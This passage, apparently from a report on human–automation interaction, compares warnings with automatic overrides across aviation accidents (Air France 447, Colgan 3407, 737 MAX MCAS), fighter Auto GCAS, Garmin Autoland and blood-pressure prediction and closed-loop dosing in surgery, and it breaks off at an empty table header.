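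The flight director may have strengthened that mistake. This is a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show how to move the nose to follow a chosen path. The bars had disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, but they came back four seconds before the continuous stall warning and stayed for nearly all of it. They were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so at first they directed the crew to raise the nose. The stall warning, a status cue, meant that the nose should be lowered, so it conflicted with the flight director, a command cue. In the icing simulator, pilots had often followed a wrong display despite the shaking they could feel, and this copilot may have done the same.

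The flight director can't explain the first pull, though, because its bars were missing for most of that time. The recorder didn't store the bars' position, so investigators had to reconstruct it.

Training may have contributed too. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off called for full thrust and a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees, close to what the copilot flew. At 38,000 feet the engines have little thrust to spare, and only lowering the nose would have worked. The copilots had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

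Disbelief and the flight director are together the best of these explanations for the 54 seconds. A louder alarm would have done little about either. The BEA recommended training in high-altitude stall recovery and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would let pilots check the warning against a number.

### Colgan 3407: a shaker and a pusher

Some aircraft warn of a stall through the controls. On the Bombardier Q400, a stick shaker vibrates the control column as the aircraft approaches a stall. If the wing then stalls, a stick pusher moves the column forward to lower the nose. By the definitions used here, the shaker is a status cue and the pusher is an override.

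On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The captain reduced power, and the crew lowered the landing gear. The aircraft lost 50 knots in 21 seconds while the autopilot held altitude by raising the nose. A red and black bar on the airspeed display marked the speed at which the stick shaker would come on, but neither pilot reacted as the speed fell towards it.

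NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes what happened next. The shaker came on at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected, and 0.4 seconds later the column moved back. The captain added power but kept pulling the column back, and the aircraft pitched up, stalled and rolled 45 degrees to the left. The pusher first activated about seven seconds after the shaker, then twice more. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the shaker began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

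The shaker had come on early because the crew, flying in icing conditions, had turned on a switch that, according to FlightGlobal, raises the speed at which the stall warning activates by 20 knots. The aircraft was slow when the warning came, but the wing still had some margin, and the ice had little effect on the aircraft's performance. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) include the conclusion that the captain's pull in response to the shaker caused the stall.

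The first officer also retracted the flaps. Pulling back and retracting the flaps is the recovery for a tailplane stall, and the crew had been talking about ice a few minutes earlier. But the NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately treating the problem as a tailplane stall. The timing also suggests a reflex, because 0.4 seconds is hardly enough time for a diagnosis. An NTSB presentation describes the captain's reaction as "startle and confusion".

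### An override that the pilot can overpower

The pusher is designed so that pilots can overpower it, which lets them stop a false activation that could be deadly close to the ground. But they overpower it by pulling back, the same movement that caused the emergency. The captain did this each time the pusher activated. A startled pilot who is already pulling cancels the override without deciding to, and may not even realise that the pusher has acted.

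To veto the autopilot function that flies collision-avoidance commands, the pilot instead has to disconnect the autopilot. Pilots are less likely to take a separate action like this by reflex, but it also takes longer, which is a disadvantage when the machine is wrong and the ground is near.

A stronger pusher might have helped, but the pusher acts only after the wing has stalled, and by then the aircraft was low and rolling steeply. A pusher that acted earlier would have had a better chance of working, but it would also have more false activations. FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the agency's account of the accident, describes the stall that the captain caused as unrecoverable.

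### The 737 MAX: MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up. To counter this and improve handling near the stall, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, or tailplane. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser's angle so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

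The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original version of MCAS worked. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and one angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It then trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

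Boeing also gave MCAS more authority than it first planned, raising the largest movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser angle during development. Repeated activations could add up to more. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reversed 2 degrees after each activation, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees further nose-down after four rounds than at the start.

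### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down several times, and they reversed it each time. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew flew on, trimming by hand, and landed.

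The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same false reading. MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time but did not fully reverse the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After two MCAS activations, the crew appear to have used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed pilots after the Lion Air crash. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the electric trim that the pilots could have used to correct it, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that someone had turned the trim back on. MCAS activated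 again five seconds later and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

Pilots therefore had two ways to override MCAS. The trim switches on the control wheel worked at once, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. The cutout switches stopped it for good but also disabled electric trim, the pilots' quickest way to undo the nose-down trim MCAS had already applied. Pulling back on the column, which normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS.

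The captain on 28 October may have succeeded partly because turning the trim off and on again with the cutout switches showed which system was causing the problem. The crew were able to run this test because they had kept reversing the trim before it built up.

### What Boeing and the FAA assumed about pilots

MCAS was hard for pilots to recognise because Boeing had left it out of the aircraft's manuals and training. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists this omission as a contributing factor. Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and to follow the existing procedure.

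That expectation affected the design, because manufacturers have to rate the severity of each possible failure and meet stricter requirements for worse ratings. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the column. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. They made F, the loss from a false action in the simplified rule for choosing between cueing and override, look small.

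The NTSB quotes the word "immediate" from the FAA's guidance. A US House transport committee investigation, published in September 2020, gave the assumed response time as four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this. In the real flights, the same fault also set off the captain's stick shaker and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggered more alerts. The Lion Air crew who landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and only the last of these would stop MCAS.

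MCAS also differed from a typical runaway in that it stopped after some seconds or when the pilot trimmed, then started again. A pilot who had just dealt with the movement could reasonably think the problem was over and turn to another alert. A simulator test that presents a single fault can measure how fast pilots respond to it, but not how long they take to pick it out from several.

### The redesign and later US rules

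In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have manufacturers of all US-designed airliners, including the 737 MAX, consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also called for better ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts come at once.

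The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly passengers again in November 2020, with new software and required simulator training. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column and still hold the aircraft level. On the accident flights the sensors differed by 20 and 59 degrees, so the new version would not have acted.

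When two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong, but not which one. The new MCAS therefore switches off when this happens, as the A330's protection did when its speed readings disagreed. Switching off is safer when pilots rarely need the protection, as with MCAS, but it would be a poor solution for a pilot who is already disoriented and depends on the machine.

In December 2020 Congress also passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to have manufacturers use realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments. In August 2024 the FAA published a revised rule on those assessments for airliners. The rule requires failures with more severe effects to be rarer. Severity depends partly on how the pilots respond, so a manufacturer that expects too much of them can still underestimate it.

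The 2020 act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern system for organising alerts. Congress lifted the deadline for the two 737 MAX models still awaiting approval. In return, it required Boeing to give the 737 MAX another source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

### Whose information was wrong

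| | Air France 447 | Colgan 3407 | 737 MAX accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's help | Warning, after a stronger protection was lost | Shaker, then pusher | MCAS, with a false shaker |
| Machine's information | Speeds wrong for about a minute, then invalid again in the stall; stall warning correct while it sounded | Correct | Angle of attack wrong throughout |
| Pilots' understanding | Never recognised the stall | Reacted wrongly to the warning | Knew the nose was being trimmed down, but probably not why |
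| Could they tell what the machine was doing? | Only partly, because the messages omitted the cause and the warning came and went | Yes, through the column, if they recognised the pusher | They could see and feel the trim move, but the manuals had not described MCAS |
| What they needed to do | Lower the nose | Let the nose go down | Restore the trim, then disconnect it and leave it off |

The Colgan and 737 MAX accidents support opposite conclusions about how much force an override should have. The Colgan captain resisted a stick pusher that was correctly lowering the nose, and a pusher that was harder to overpower might have helped. The 737 MAX crews needed a system that was easier to overpower, because theirs was lowering the nose when it shouldn't have.

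In both the Colgan and 737 MAX emergencies, though, the pilots felt the column shake and a machine force the nose down. A 737 MAX pilot who had learned from Colgan to trust the shaker and lower the nose would have helped MCAS put the aircraft into a dive.

The false and real stall warnings differed in what the other instruments showed. On the 737 MAX flights, the captain's and first officer's speeds and altitudes disagreed, and so did the two angle-of-attack sensors. At Buffalo, the airspeed display confirmed that the aircraft was getting slow. A stall warning could show whether independent sensors agree that the wing is near the stall. An angle-of-attack display like the one the BEA suggested would need to do the same, because a display driven only by the faulty sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines flight would have shown 74.5 degrees and supported the false warning.

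## Taking control from the pilot: Auto GCAS and emergency autoland

The stick pusher and MCAS both took control from pilots who were awake and pulling the other way. A fighter needs an override that also works when the pilot is unconscious, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain and cause a blackout within seconds. The US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which steers an F-16 away from the ground at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot.

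The Air Force first tried warning pilots, with limited success. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that reducing accidents much further would require systems that fly the aircraft as well as warn the pilot.

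### Predicting the last possible recovery

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a briefing by the NASA manager of the flight tests, sets out how the system works:

1. The navigation system supplies the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. A computer scans a stored map of ground heights around the projected path. It keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a side view of the terrain ahead.
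3. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot flies that recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

The computer also allows for errors in the map, the navigation and its own prediction. None of this involves machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out.

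Earlier systems judged danger by height above the ground, but the height needed for a recovery varies widely. The table shows a simplified calculation of that height for an aircraft flying at a constant 500 knots with its wings already level, assuming an immediate 5-g pull.

| | 10-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost during the pull | 26 metres | 790 metres |
| Extra height lost if the pull starts 1.5 seconds later | 67 metres | 330 metres |

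No single height limit would work, because one high enough to save the pilot in a steep dive would trigger constantly during low flying. The designers therefore measured the time left before a recovery would become impossible.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Ranking the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots who find it a hindrance can switch it off, and then they lose its protection.

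To find out what pilots would tolerate, the test team had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. These flights gave the latest moment at which a pilot would still regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. The system has to act between that moment and the last possible recovery, an interval the designers call the nuisance budget.

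Aviation Today (2018) reports that test pilot Billie Flynn put the threshold at 1.5 seconds. By then, a pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up. Waiting this long avoids annoying pilots and also checks for incapacity without a sensor on the pilot. In the simplified rule, p is now close to one, because the threat is almost certainly real and the pilot almost certainly isn't dealing with it. There is also too little time left for a cue to work.

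Doing no harm sometimes requires Auto GCAS not to act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that prevent a recovery when a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed, when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, and during refuelling or landing. MCAS had no comparable check on its single sensor. These limits also mean that Auto GCAS does not help a pilot who becomes disoriented while landing, a gap much like the one left by the height limit on TCAS commands at Washington.

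The same requirements let the pilot interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection or switch the system off. A startled pilot could misuse the ability to override the system, as the Colgan captain did with the stick pusher. But the captain's instinctive pull worked against the pusher, while pulling after Auto GCAS has rolled the aircraft upright helps the recovery.

The pilot can also start a recovery manually, which Skoog says is meant for disorientation. This suits a pilot who has recognised the disorientation and only needs to start the recovery, but not one who still feels level.

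### The student who woke up in a dive

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student with the call sign Ocho was flying an F-16 over the American Southwest, practising air combat with an instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, in a second F-16. According to Shapiro's Air Force account, *Point of Recovery*, the student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while O'Sullivan repeatedly radioed "Two recover".

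Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and began a 5-g pull. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student describes waking to the instructor's voice, being confused for about a second, seeing the ground approaching fast and pulling up. The system had already started its recovery, and the student's pull added to it.

O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. After they landed, the recording from the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, showed that the system had engaged while the student was unconscious.

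We can't tell from this incident what would have happened without Auto GCAS, because the student did wake up and pull up. The best reason to call it a save is that the system acts only when it predicts almost no room for delay, and the student was confused for about a second. Most safety equipment acts earlier, which makes it harder to say whether the person would have coped alone.

### What the number of saves leaves out

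The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the manufacturer's Israeli branch put the count at no fewer than 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected Auto GCAS to save 10 pilots and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast. But a count of saves leaves out the number of hours flown and any crashes the system caused or failed to prevent.

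The Air Force halted the Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s because of misleading data on crashes by disoriented pilots. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the decision in 2003, found that the study behind it had not accounted for flying hours. He added them to the accident reports and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, with fewer due to combat and mechanical failure.

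A fairer measure is the risk ratio, which LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, borrow from systems that prevent mid-air collisions. In simplified form it is

R = (N + U + I)/W.

W is the number of ground collisions expected without the system. Of the collisions expected with it, N is the number it was not meant to prevent, U is the number it was meant to prevent but did not, and I is the number it causes. A ratio below one means the system makes flying safer.

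In an invented example, W is 20, N is 2 and U is 1, so the system saves 17 aircraft. The ratio is 0.2 if the system causes one crash and 0.9 if it causes 15. In the second case it has done almost no good overall, even though it still saves 17 aircraft.

There is no sign that Auto GCAS has caused crashes on anything like that scale. Shapiro reports that the tests completed in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Skoog counts another 2,500 recoveries over 22 years of earlier development. The system also saved its own test aircraft during that period, in 1995.

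Those are good reasons to believe the recovery works, but test flights can't rule out rare faults. LeClair and colleagues propose that on a light aircraft in cruise, a faulty activation should create a risk of collision no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. Testers would need about 300,000 hours without such a fault to be 95 per cent confident, from test flights alone, of meeting that limit. The F-16 programme's final tests took 141 hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. LeClair and colleagues therefore recommend simulating very large numbers of flights with randomly varied conditions.

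Another common figure, that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, is an estimate from applying the design to past accidents, not a reduction measured in service.

### Crashes with no automatic recovery

On 9 April 2019, a Japanese F-35 dived into the Pacific during a night training flight, killing the pilot. Japan's air force concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented without realising it. An override has the clearest advantage over a cue when a pilot is disoriented without knowing it, but this aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives June 2019 as the planned start date for fitting it to F-35s.

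An F-16 of the Wisconsin Air National Guard crashed in Michigan on the night of 8 December 2020, killing its pilot. Air Force investigators attributed the crash to the pilot becoming disoriented in poor weather while dealing with a navigation problem. Auto GCAS can't predict a collision unless it has the aircraft's position, so its rules keep it from acting when the navigation data are unreliable. A navigation fault can therefore distract or disorient a pilot and disable automatic recovery at the same time. On Air France 447, the loss of the speed readings similarly left the crew without stall protection just as they had to fly by hand.

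Taiwan's older F-16s have no Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes two emergencies less than a month apart. In December 2025, a pilot blacked out in a hard turn and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before waking to repeated radio calls from another pilot and pulling up. On 6 January 2026, another F-16 crashed into the sea at night.

The first pilot survived because the aircraft was high enough to leave time to wake up. Whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the second crash depends on what caused it. A former F-16 instructor warned against simply blaming the system's absence, since it relies on the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

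After a fatal crash in 2018, Taiwan asked for Auto GCAS for F-16s with analogue flight controls. The American design needs digital controls, so engineers had to develop a hybrid. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software in July, and that it was still being tested in October.

### How pilots came to accept it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that Auto GCAS avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work, and because its recovery maneuver, a wings-level 5-g pull, was what they would have done themselves.

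The head-up display also helped, because two arrow-shaped marks on it move towards each other as a recovery gets closer, so the takeover isn't a complete surprise. Drivers in the Tsukuba experiments likewise accepted interventions more readily when they could not be surprised by them.

The marks could also encourage risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly, or could fly more aggressively, believing the system will always step in. Counting saves would make this behaviour look like success, because the system has more occasions to intervene when pilots get into more trouble.

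Test pilots know the system unusually well, so their views may not be typical. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* surveyed 142 pilots in operational F-16 units. Those who found the system easier to use also tended to find it more useful, but the relationship was only moderate. Ease of use may matter less for a system that intervenes on very few flights.

### A gentler version for light aircraft

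Military use is spreading. Israel plans to install Auto GCAS on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the navy will install it on two types of carrier aircraft. Aviation Today found in 2018 that neither Boeing nor Airbus had near-term plans for it on airliners.

LeClair and colleagues, whose work the FAA sponsored, want to bring Auto GCAS to light aircraft. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so a recovery has to start earlier, when the pilot may still have the situation under control. They consider it acceptable for the system to act when an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot has four to ten seconds left.

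An experimental system flew on 53 test flights. It had few nuisance activations and avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software. One way to delay a gentle recovery is to let the computer choose among several escape paths, so that the aircraft can turn away from a mountain it could not climb over.

A pilot can fairly easily recognise and cancel a false activation in clear daylight. In cloud, the pilot would have to compare other instruments to decide whether the activation was false, and would have little time to do it. LeClair and colleagues want a distinct visual and spoken alert when the system acts, partly so that pilots don't disconnect it by mistake.

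They also leave open what should happen after the recovery. The autopilot could disconnect, as on a fighter, or keep flying until the pilot chooses to take over. The second option is safer for a pilot who is still disoriented once the wings are level.

### When the machine has time to ask

Some emergencies leave time to check whether the pilot can respond. In 2019, the aircraft electronics maker Garmin introduced Autoland for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears incapacitated and does not respond to a prompt. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any point.

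There is no time for Auto GCAS to query the pilot, so it treats the pilot's failure to pull up as evidence that it should take control. Autoland can query the pilot first because an aircraft in steady flight is in no immediate danger, and because a needless takeover does less harm. Such a takeover would probably cause an unplanned landing and some disruption to other traffic.

### Colorado, December 2025

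Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that they were flying a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers when a pressurisation problem triggered the aircraft's emergency descent mode. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* puts the failure at 23,000 feet. At that height, a person without extra oxygen can usually think clearly for only a few minutes.

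FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the head of Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the King Air, told CBS that Autoland activated by itself after cabin pressure became unsafe. The pilots put on oxygen masks and left the system engaged. It sent automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated, and the FAA said controllers had lost communication with the aircraft, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

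The operator said that neither pilot had been incapacitated and that they had deliberately left Autoland in control as a conservative decision, citing cloud, icing, mountainous terrain and uncertainty about why the cabin had lost pressure. The pilots could have taken over, but the system let them choose only between full automatic control and none. They kept watching it, ready to fly by hand if it made a mistake. According to AIN, the company said the pilots had put a safe outcome above all other factors.

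That explanation comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew, but the decision still makes sense. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices, so the two pilots had reason to doubt their own fitness to fly. The machine had taken control by override, but the crew then chose to let it fly, and with minutes available they could still veto it later.

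The flight showed that Autoland could land an aircraft safely in a real emergency. It did not show that the check for incapacity was reliable, since the system reported to controllers that a conscious crew was incapacitated. The check depends on someone pressing a button, so it can mistake two pilots busy with oxygen masks for two who have passed out. The mistake did little harm on this flight, but controllers may plan differently if they believe nobody is flying than if they know a crew is watching.

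The opposite error is more dangerous for a disoriented pilot, who can answer any prompt at once and may still be flying a steepening turn towards the ground. In that case, monitoring the aircraft's path works better than prompting the pilot. LeClair and colleagues note that regulators have already approved autopilots for light aircraft that engage automatically when the aircraft leaves its safe range of flight. But if ice blocks the tube that measures airspeed, such an autopilot may wrongly detect a stall and push the nose down.

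## Low blood pressure in surgery: prompts against automatic dosing

An anaesthetist usually has more time than a pilot heading for the ground, but also more to watch. The anaesthetist follows the patient's heart rate, breathing, oxygen level and blood pressure while adjusting several drugs. Anaesthetic drugs and bleeding can lower blood pressure. Researchers usually count it as too low when mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, stays below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. To raise it, the anaesthetist can give fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels) or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

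Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, analysed recordings from 2,022 patients, most of them in surgery, and found at least one episode of low blood pressure in 83 per cent. The median episode lasted two minutes, and the median patient spent a total of 13 minutes below the limit. Patients with low pressure during surgery have more heart and kidney damage afterwards and are more likely to die. According to *Hypotension Prediction Index Software to Prevent Intraoperative Hypotension during Major Non-Cardiac Surgery*, the protocol for a European study, anaesthetists mostly treat low pressure after it has occurred, when the body has already exhausted its own ways of compensating.

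In a trial of 1,598 patients, extra on-screen alerts and pager messages about low blood pressure did not reduce patients' exposure to it, perhaps because the pressure had already fallen when the alerts appeared.

### A forecast and a pump

The Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by the US company Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to prompt the anaesthetist before blood pressure falls too low. Its developers searched more than 2.6 million features of the blood pressure waveform and kept 23. A statistical model uses these to calculate a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning that low pressure is more likely in the next few minutes. The alarm sounds above 85 by default.

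The number is a status cue, but researchers have often combined it with a treatment protocol. In one protocol, the anaesthetist responds to an index above 80 by checking measurements that help identify the cause, then gives a treatment such as 250 millilitres of fluid or a small dose of a vasopressor. The protocol makes the alarm work more like a command cue.

A closed-loop controller gives the drug itself. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes one that receives the measured pressure, compares it with a target and sets the rate of a vasopressor infusion. Many such controllers use some version of the formula

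rate = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

Here e is the target pressure minus the measured pressure, and the three constants set how strongly the controller responds. The first term depends on the present shortfall, the second on the shortfall accumulated so far, and the third on how fast it is changing. The second term matters because many patients need a steady dose to stay at the target. Once they reach it, e is zero, and a controller with only the first term would stop the drug.

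Automatic dosing is closer to an autopilot holding altitude than to an override. The anaesthetist chooses the target blood pressure, starts the pump and can stop it, but nobody approves each change of dose.

### Trials of the index

Most trials of the index measure how far and for how long the pressure falls below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. A patient who spends 20 minutes at 60 mmHg during a 250-minute operation scores 5 × 20 / 250, or 0.4 mmHg.

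In Amsterdam, Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 68 patients to the index with a treatment protocol or to standard care, and 60 completed the trial. The median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes without it. Three later papers also found a benefit: *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021), *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (2024), and *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026), a trial in women having caesareans. The table gives each group's median score, where lower is better.

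| Trial | Patients analysed | With the index | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2020 | 60 | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2021 | 99 | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
| General anaesthesia, 2024 | 60 | 0.02 mmHg | 0.37 mmHg |
| Caesareans, 2026 | 96 | 0.24 mmHg | 1.67 mmHg |

Maheshwari and colleagues, however, found no difference in 2020, in the largest of the first four trials.

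Not all the positive results show that the forecast itself helped. In the 2024 trial, anaesthetists treated the comparison group only once the pressure was below 65, so almost any earlier trigger would have done better. In the caesarean trial, the index group had a finger cuff that measures pressure continuously, while the comparison group apparently had intermittent readings from an ordinary cuff. Tsoumpa and colleagues found that patients treated with the index also had more high blood pressure and received more of one vasopressor, a sign that some of the treatment was unnecessary.

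### Whether anaesthetists acted on the alarm

Maheshwari and colleagues' result may partly reflect alarms that nobody acted on. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, a 2023 report of a chest-surgery trial that did find a benefit, cites a later analysis of Maheshwari and colleagues' data. In that analysis, which counted only episodes in which clinicians had intervened after an alarm, patients treated with the index had less low blood pressure. This is weak evidence, because clinicians may have intervened in the episodes that were easiest to treat.

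The largest trial of the hypotension prediction index, with 917 patients, did not record how often anaesthetists followed its protocol. Compliance is a concern, and *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance* (Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues, 2025) reports a feasibility study of redesigned alerts.

Frequent false alarms give clinicians a reason not to respond. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, a 2026 study of critically ill patients on dialysis, reported a median of 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. These patients were less stable than most people in surgery, so the rate in an operating theatre is probably lower.

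### Does the index just restate the current pressure?

The sharpest criticism came from *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022), which identified a flaw in how the developers had chosen examples. The developers took examples of danger from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of low pressure, whatever the pressure was at that moment, but took examples of safety only from the middle of half-hour stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

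Suppose two patients both have a pressure of 70, then one drops below 65 and the other recovers. The data could include the first patient's reading as an example of danger, but not the second's as an example of safety. In data chosen this way, a pressure below 75 always precedes an episode, so a program could seem very accurate by learning that rule. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that the index had learned little else. They also found that most later tests of the index seemed to have the same flaw, and that only one of eight had compared it with the current pressure.

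Davies and colleagues replied with a new analysis that included the moments the original method had left out. (Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, which paid the publication fee.) In random pairs of moments, one followed by low pressure within five minutes and one not, the index rated the first as riskier about 92 per cent of the time. Current pressure distinguished them equally well, at about 93 per cent.

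The paper still argued that the index is more than a copy of the pressure. At a pressure of 75 mmHg, for example, the index could be anywhere from 7 to 98. The paper added that any measurement that changes gradually will predict its own near future. Both points are true, but neither gives an anaesthetist a reason to prefer the index if the pressure already on the monitor predicts equally well.

They argued, more practically, that treating every patient whose pressure reached 72 mmHg would be overtreatment, because only 18 per cent of readings at exactly 72 led to low pressure within 15 minutes. But the index has a similar problem. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, followed 100 surgical patients and found that 32 per cent of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 33 per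 cent for a plain alarm at 72. An alarm at 73 agreed with the index 97 per cent of the time.

The index may also give less warning than its 5-to-15-minute forecasts suggest. In the dialysis study, alarms came an average of 103 seconds before the episodes they predicted.

The critics' case is therefore strong, at least for the default alarm. The index may still have helped in the trials by getting anaesthetists to treat patients earlier, but a plain alarm set at 72 or 73 might do the same at much lower cost. The extra alerts in the trial of 1,598 patients did not test this, because they came only when systolic pressure, the peak in each heartbeat, was below 80. Mulder and colleagues called for research comparing the index with alarms based on mean pressure.

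### Trials of automatic dosing

The trials of closed-loop controllers are smaller. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) found six randomised trials, with 215 patients in all, that compared a controller with manual dosing (*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*). Joosten and colleagues ran three of the trials.

| Patients | Automatic / manual | Main measure | Period |
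|---|---|---|---|
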